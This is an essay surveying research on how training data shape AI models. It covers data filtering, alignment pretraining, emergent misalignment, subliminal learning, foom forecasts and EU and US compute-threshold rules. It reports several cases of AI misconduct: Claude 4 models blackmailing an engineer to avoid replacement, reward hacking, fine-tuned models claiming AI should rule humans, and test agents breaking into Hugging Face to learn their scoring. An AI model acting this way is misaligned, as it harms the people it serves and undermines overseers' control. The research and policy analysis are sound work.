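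More impressively, the filtered models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can *fine-tune* it, meaning train it further on a smaller dataset. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. Circuit breaking, one of the older safeguards, scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics. It failed even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so the knowledge had been in the weights all along. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia did not give them this knowledge. This is about as clear a case as the field has of particular competence coming from particular documents.

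The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search engine could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking did block the use of supplied passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this weakness by supplying sensitive documents only to users it trusts.

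O'Brien and colleagues expected that fine-tuning the filtered models on false biology documents would suppress the real knowledge further, but it often raised the models' benchmark scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the field to use hints in the questions. If so, training on documents that make false claims can still help a model answer benchmark questions correctly.

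### How fine a filter can be

Anthropic's first published results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

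of the model's advantage over guessing, without a significant loss on harmless tests. The unfiltered model had little such knowledge to begin with, so the experiment can't say how a filter would do on a very capable one.

Choosing the filter was also harder than expected. In a synthetic test, a large language model following written instructions recognised harmful documents best. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the trained model had slightly more harmful knowledge than when a small classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples did the filtering alone.

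Both teams kept or dropped whole documents, but models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, the network still received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

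Researchers trained networks of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest network, replacing individual tokens made training on medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing whole documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

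The 7,000 figure is less certain than the ordering. In these runs the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grows roughly with the square of the weights. A model with 1/7,000 of the compute used for the 1.8-billion-weight model would have about 1/84 as many weights, or 21 million, which is smaller than any network in the experiment. The figure therefore seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the measured range. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily with size, which is encouraging because big models might have reconstructed the missing subject from the remaining text.

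Another worry was that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to decline questions about it. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with replaced tokens refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn because the network only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

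Another approach keeps sensitive knowledge in the network but confines it to modules that a developer can switch on or off. Anthropic presented a method for doing this in July 2026. It changes the training procedure as well as the training data.

### Why toxic text behaves differently

Filtering training data has worked less well for preventing bad behaviour than for removing factual knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered and rewrote unsafe text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of the filtered models and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour, even after safety training.

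O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how precise the target is. A specialised scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't seen it is unlikely to produce it by accident, whereas being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model might even need examples of bad conduct to learn what to avoid. This explanation is a guess that fits the results so far, but it can be tested. If it is right, adding good examples should improve conduct more than removing bad ones.

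### Adding stories about good and bad AI

Web text includes much about AI, from research papers on deceptive systems to films about murderous computers. A model trained to predict this text might come to behave like the AI described in it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. *Alignment* here means acting as developers and users intend. They had language models write roughly 15 million documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice, behaving well in some and badly in others. They mixed these documents into pretraining at about 1% of the tokens. They also trained a separate model on text with most discussion of AI removed.

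Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
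| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than removal, as predicted. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They made no difference in new situations. Choosing at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may only mean that these models had little preference either way.

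Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply reproduce the behaviour in their training data. The good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four points. Each model was trained only once, and the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which commercial models now go through.

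For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents, while a third copy got neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents gave similar results on most tests, and both did at least as well as no documents. On agentic tasks, the three copies were indistinguishable on average.

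The researchers suggest that either kind of document makes the subject of misconduct more salient, so that later training can more easily instil good behaviour. They used a limited amount of text and added it only after pretraining, so the effect might last longer with more text or if the text were added earlier.

### Explaining reasons, and starting early

Anthropic got longer-lasting effects by training on different text. When its Claude 4 models were placed in a fictional company and threatened with replacement, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had covered conversations but not tool use, and that the models therefore reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining when the setting was unfamiliar. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name than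 when it was called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents about the principles they wanted Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that act on them. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and included no safety training, so the two companies' results conflict less than they seem to.

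A second set of experiments compared examples of good behaviour. Training on 30 million tokens in which the model declines a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of advice to *users* facing ethical dilemmas lowered it to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of the scenarios with reasons. The actions in these datasets would not have predicted these results, because even the least effective examples showed the right action every time.

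The order of training data can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments on the values at stake into about 10% of their pretraining documents. The comments appeared throughout one model's pretraining and only near the end of another's. Both models were trained to predict the same tokens, with the same architecture and post-training. The model trained on the comments from the start followed the written principles better and chose fewer harmful actions in unfamiliar dilemmas. Late exposure didn't help with the dilemmas, but it worked at least as well as early exposure against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

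If order is part of the training procedure and not of the dataset, this is hard to reconcile with Betker's view. His usual reply, that more training would close the gap, also looks weak, because the early model's advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points, for 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, to 19 points, for 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Their questions resembled the added documents more closely, though, so they may have missed the effect of early exposure.

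### Insecure code and unrelated misconduct

Adding training data for one kind of task can also change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and gives no warning. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

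A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for the code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data didn't show the broad misconduct. Nobody could have predicted from the code alone which of the two models would misbehave.

Fine-tuning on many datasets can cause emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% of the time after fine-tuning on either bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, and 35% after risky financial advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, also reports misalignment after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. The researchers found an internal signal that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this signal made a model misbehave, and weakening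 it made the misbehaviour rarer. A little fine-tuning on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a network to imitate many kinds of character, and that a narrow dataset makes one kind more likely. An assistant that hides security holes from a beginner resembles a malicious character, while one helping with a class doesn't. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that most strongly activated the internal signals involved, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant pattern in a network before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could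 partly predict from a model's earlier internal signals which questions would later draw bad answers.

Betker could accept all this, since the fine-tuning data had its surprising effect because of the much larger dataset that came before. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the earlier data directly in a small experiment. It pretrained models on artificial tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" variant, then trained the models to switch variants on one task. For an easy task, the share of misaligned material in pretraining had little effect on how far the switch spread to other tasks. For a hard task, a larger share raised the spread, measured relative to the change on the trained task, from about 0.20 to 0.37.

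The training procedure also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It tended to appear after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became noticeably misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and datasets, so nobody can yet say which is right. Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect an avoidable training artifact, which may be true of fine-tuning with a known target, but a developer who doesn't know that the data contain a problem has less reason to stop early.

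### Number lists that pass on a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through training text that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, discard any answer that contains something else, and train the student on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal. Shuffling the numbers within each answer removes the effect.

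Cloud and colleagues saw it when teacher and student started from the same model, and not between different ones. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that both start from weights $\theta_0$, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in outputs for a small change in weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. One small step of gradient descent, of size $\eta$, that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

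$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves partly towards it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step using the teacher's exact outputs, while real students take many steps on sampled text.

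Later work supports the result in part. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated requests. A student from the same model improved at counting letters after training on those answers, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student from another family, Nemotron, trained on the same answers and scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training.

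But transfer does not require matching starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it between models that differed in their initial weights, pretraining text, order of data, size or architecture. Sometimes a trait passed from one model to another but not back. Perhaps networks trained on broadly similar text develop similar enough internals for traits to transfer. That would support data determination, although one-way transfer suggests that the receiving network still makes a difference.

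The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each matrix of weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. The original model's rate was 9%.

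Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* disagrees about the cause, reporting that the effect doesn't need low-rank adapters. One study used chat models and the other used mostly plain text predictors, which may explain part of the disagreement. Whatever the cause, identical numbers had very different effects depending on the adapter rank, the prompt and the student model.

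*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that the signal comes from a few *divergence tokens*, positions in the number lists where teachers with different traits would have picked different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training mostly stops the transfer. Finding them requires comparing models, and a filter that checks text for dangerous content would pass every list.

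Subliminal learning shows that a document's effect on a model doesn't depend on the document alone. This doesn't refute Betker outright, since he was describing models trained from scratch on a whole dataset, and the student models had already been pretrained. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a less unusual example, in which two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had earlier trained on documents describing different principles.

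### Facts, reasoning and rewards

Filtering works best on specialised facts, because they come from a small set of documents that a program can recognise. Reasoning is much harder to filter, apparently because almost any text helps to teach it. In the open-book test, models without hazardous knowledge could still read a passage and apply it. Small networks trained on strings of brackets even learned to look back for a matching earlier symbol, so excluding a subject wouldn't have kept that ability out. A capable enough model might also work out a missing fact from permitted ones. The filtered models in these experiments were too small to test that properly, and Rathi and Radford's encouraging trend was measured only up to 1.8 billion weights.

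Dispositions formed in reinforcement learning pose a different problem, because the model generates much of the data itself after filtering. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas they hadn't trained on. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learns to collect rewards without doing the task, known as *reward hacking*, may also begin to misbehave in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that ordinary safety training then made MacDiarmid's model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent.

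Earlier text could still change what the model learned from reward hacking. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character, the wider misconduct disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues, who had more success than most with such documents, don't expect them to stop a model from learning to reward hack. To prevent that, a developer has to change the reward so that cheating doesn't earn it.

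## What general-purpose learning implies for misuse, forecasts and regulation

All of these safety experiments ended with a test of the finished model, and reading the training code couldn't have replaced that test. Tice and colleagues used the same procedure to train models that behaved very differently, and someone reading only the code couldn't tell which was which.

When a learning procedure is general, the same code can produce a generator of faces or a generator of cars, so someone who reads only the code can't tell which one a company has built. By contrast, a conventional chess program that can castle has a few lines about castling, and an auditor can look for them. Whatever StyleGAN learned about noses is in its weights rather than its code, and researchers can so far interpret only fragments of what such weights do.

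Code sets some limits on what a model can do. A network that outputs pictures can't write an email, and a training plan shows roughly how much compute a run will use. The training data reveal more, since a model that has seen no medical text will know little medicine. But nobody can read trillions of tokens, and a careful reader would still miss some effects, such as the preference for cats that student models picked up from lists of numbers. Developers therefore have to test the trained model. This is true whether data or architecture contributes more to competence, because the code leaves much of the model's behavior undetermined.

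### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

Because the learning procedure is general, a harmless program and a harmful one can share nearly all their code. Someone can redirect the method by giving it different data, or by keeping the data and changing the objective.

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described a case of the second kind in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Urbina's company used a generative model to propose new medicines. Other models scored each proposal, and predicted toxicity lowered the score. To prepare for a conference on how new technology might affect weapons control, the researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised it. In under six hours the program produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. They published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

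The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) interprets the experiment as showing how easily a user can redirect such a program, but not that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted, because nobody made or tested them. Turning a list of structures into a weapon would also take ingredients, equipment and skill.

The change took little work because drug developers had already collected data on toxicity in order to avoid it. A model that predicts toxicity well enough to screen out poisons can also be used to find them. Deleting the toxicity data would have prevented the misuse, but it would also have made the program worse at designing safe medicines. In a field where nobody has collected such data, the same method would have had no measure of harm to optimise. General learning methods therefore make misuse easier mainly where the relevant measurements already exist.

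### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden leaps

The source of competence also matters for forecasts of how suddenly AI could improve. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on Hanson's blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, well before modern language models. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours.

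Hanson held that capability lies mostly in accumulated knowledge and many specialised skills. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and that new architectures would add little. In a 2014 post on the same blog, he estimated that a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules, too many for one project to improve by itself. He compared the idea of a lone inventor of superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith who forges "industry" in his workshop and commands the town to bow down before it.

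Yudkowsky held that capability comes from a few general mechanisms. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level intelligence, and perhaps only one or two important ones. His main evidence was evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but only humans do science, and he attributed most of that difference in ability to better algorithms. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture, which required no great change in the brain's design.

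These views lead to different predictions about one project pulling ahead. Suppose that a project's abilities grow at rate $g_p$ and the rest of the world's at rate $g_w$. The ratio between them after time $t$ is

$$R(t) = R(0)\,e^{(g_p - g_w)\,t}.$$

A project that starts with a thousandth of the world's capability must double that ratio about ten times to draw level. To do that in four weeks, it has to double the ratio every 2.8 days. Rapid growth everywhere doesn't help, because it raises the world's growth rate as well as the project's. Hanson asked what could give one project such an advantage when others can buy or copy most improvements. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to redesign itself would raise $g_p$ with each improvement, and that rivals built differently couldn't use its discoveries.

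### How the predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, compared the two men's predictions with what happened over the following 15 years. The table covers the points most relevant to data and design.

| Disputed point | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand | Promising | Close to hopeless | Models that learn from raw text overtook it |
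| Computing power | A main source of progress | Secondary; a 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | Compute grew enormously and drove much of the progress |
| Designs of rival systems | Would converge, so improvements would spread | Would stay different, so improvements would stay local | Most developers adopted the transformer |
| Knowledge from human civilisation | Essential | Mostly dispensable with the right design | Essential for language models, dispensable in Go |
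| Insights still needed | Many small ones | A handful | Still in dispute |

The essay gives Hanson a slight lead, but several readers disputed the scoring in the comments. One pointed out that developers mostly retrain models from scratch instead of reusing old ones, which would be surprising if Hanson were right. Others noted that developers can't simply merge the knowledge in two language models unless the models share their early training. Rivals can still use distillation to train their models on each other's answers, so the barrier Yudkowsky expected exists but is easy to bypass.

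A language model uses a general mechanism to learn from human content, and it needs an enormous amount of compute. Hanson was right that content matters, but he expected people to enter it by hand. Yudkowsky was right that one general mechanism could cover many domains, but he expected it to need little human knowledge and only modest hardware.

The record so far favours Hanson on whether one project will pull ahead, since open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. But his prediction and Yudkowsky's differ most about a stage at which AI does AI research better than people do, and evidence from years when people did most of that research can't settle the disagreement.

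Neither man has given up his central position. In *AI Risk Again*, from March 2023, Hanson wrote that a leap would require one project to keep a decisive innovation to itself and manage its own enormous growth. He expected the wider transition to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. He also found chatbots an odd cause for alarm, because he saw them as unlike the feared systems, which would improve themselves, act as agents and hide their intentions. That contrast has weakened now that companies run language models as agents and use them for research.

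A month later, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson put the probability of the leap scenario well below one percent. He reasoned that innovations rarely arrive in one big lump, rarely improve abilities across the board and rarely stay secret for long. If each of these exceptions had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. A reader replied that they aren't independent, because an AI that could improve itself would both be broadly useful and produce sudden progress. The probability then depends mostly on whether such an AI is possible, which is the original disagreement.

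Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that general systems had turned out to need even less architectural complexity than he had argued, which unpleasantly surprised him. He conceded that scaling alone had taken them further than he expected, and concluded that capabilities could rise quickly before any self-improvement began. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that building AI smarter than humans at everything would end life on Earth. The book calls for international monitoring of even small clusters of advanced chips and a ban on publishing more efficient methods. Both measures fit his view, because limits on chips would soon fail if a few insights could make up for having fewer of them. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends a version of the older position, arguing that researchers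 have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence far more powerful than language models.

### Whether AI could do the work on data

If progress comes mainly from data, reliance on human experts might limit its speed, which would favour Hanson. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. He says pretraining data improved mostly because researchers learned which text helps and filtered it laboriously, and hardly at all because they paid people to write. A researcher can test a filter by training small models on the filtered text and scoring them, and an AI system could run the same experiments. Patel and Han, who measured a larger gain from data than from model design, accept that their result is compatible with a sharp acceleration if AI takes over this research.

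Greenblatt is less sure about the later stages of training, where companies buy tasks and example answers from experts. He argues that developers now understand better which training tasks to build and use AI to build many of them. He also guesses that companies spend ten to twenty times as much on compute as on data. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the world economy, but the economy would stop without it. The objection is fair because a small budget item can still be indispensable. Greenblatt's more direct estimate is that capping each company's spending on expert-made data at about $100 million a year would slow progress by less than a quarter, though this is an informed guess that nobody outside the companies can check.

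Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, followed by perhaps four or five years' worth of progress in one year. *State of play of AI progress* disagrees, arguing that major advances come from researchers who explore data and run big experiments on a hunch, while AI systems optimise narrow scores by trial and error. Greenblatt partly agrees. He thinks decisions about the largest training runs are the hardest part to automate, because a company gets so few attempts.

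Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Each new kind of AI system would start without suitable data, and collecting it would delay every generation by roughly the same amount. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months of research and each later one takes half as long as the last. If data collection adds a quarter to each generation's research time, the generations take 15, 7.5 and 3.75 months, and keep shrinking towards zero. If it adds a fixed three months, they take 15, 9 and 6 months, and none ever takes less than three. AI could shorten the delay when the data are computer code, but it has much less control over how long a clinical trial or a harvest takes.

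### How the law defines a general-purpose model

Laws have to state which models they cover, ideally before developers train and test those models. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into their own systems. A company can't easily measure these capabilities in advance, so the European Commission supplied a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

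Under that rule, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training takes more than $10^{23}$ FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into pictures or video. An earlier draft set the threshold at $10^{22}$, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Models above the threshold are still excluded if they only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather. The guidelines don't bind courts or companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

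Training a transformer takes about $6ND$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with a billion weights therefore reaches $10^{23}$ FLOPs after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on the same text reaches $10^{25}$ FLOPs. At that threshold the Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* and imposes heavier duties, while US states set a higher threshold.

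| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above $10^{23}$ FLOPs, plus the output test | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applies since August 2025; full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU, systemic risk | $10^{25}$ FLOPs | Also model evaluations, cybersecurity, incident reports | The same |
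| California, SB 53 | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Large developers publish safety frameworks; developers report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Similar, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's law also describes generality in words. It covers models that developers train on a broad dataset, design for general output and can adapt to many tasks.

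The drug-discovery program falls outside all of these definitions because it used little compute, produced no text or pictures and did one kind of work. These laws regulate models that can do many things, so they don't address Urbina and colleagues' warning that a method with one function can be used for opposite purposes.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold assumes something like Sutton's view that general methods become more capable as computation grows. It does not account for what a model learned from. It is practical because a company can estimate compute before training starts and an official can check the estimate against chips and electricity. Under the EU guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30%.

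The strongest objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it covers less as methods improve. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train in 2020. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt estimates that the same compute would now produce a model moderately better than GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. On that estimate, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than a thirtieth of the compute set by the EU's systemic-risk threshold, which GPT-4 exceeded. Distillation widens the gap between a model's counted compute and its capability. The guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, even data it discards, but they exclude synthetic data that is publicly available.

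Lawmakers left some room to respond. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations, and California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. A compute threshold is also better for finding the largest developers than for measuring danger, because the most capable new models still take the most compute.

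### Controls on data

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that release open-source models, to publish a summary of its training content. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes the Commission's template for the summary. Providers name their main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, which helps copyright holders in particular. The summary is a weak guide to dangerous abilities, because specialised knowledge can come from a small share of documents, and a list of big websites won't show whether the training data included those documents.

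A more ambitious idea is to keep the riskiest data away from most developers. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in *Science* a set of *biosecurity data levels*, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover measurements that link a dangerous pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Only approved researchers could use these data, on secure computers. The scheme has no legal force, but some developers already leave out risky data voluntarily. The Arc Institute, for example, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans.

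Both kinds of control rely on Betker's causal claim being true at least for specialised facts, and the filtering experiments support it to that extent. Restricting data should work best when the data are costly laboratory measurements that a model can't work out by reasoning. The most serious objection is that restrictions can't recall data people have already copied. Other researchers restored part of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on viral sequences. Controls could also slow vaccine and treatment research that needs the same measurements.

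### Testing the finished model

Testing requires only procedure generality, because a good test can detect a skill whether it came from the data, the architecture or a long run of reinforcement learning. EU law lets a provider whose model was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs use benchmark results to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the heavier duties still apply while the Commission decides. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

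Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. If a model behaves well in $n$ independent trials, the failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in ten million requests. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

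The second assumption is harder to defend. Hanson trusts owners to notice when a profitable AI changes its behaviour, but in *AI Risk Again* he acknowledges that a system could defeat testing by hiding its intentions. A simpler failure already occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

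A test also covers only the version that the developer tested. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the $10^{23}$ line, that is about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Fine-tuning a model of 32 billion weights on two million tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, which is roughly 80,000 times less. Yet Betley and colleagues found that a small fine-tuning run on insecure code can change a model's behaviour broadly.
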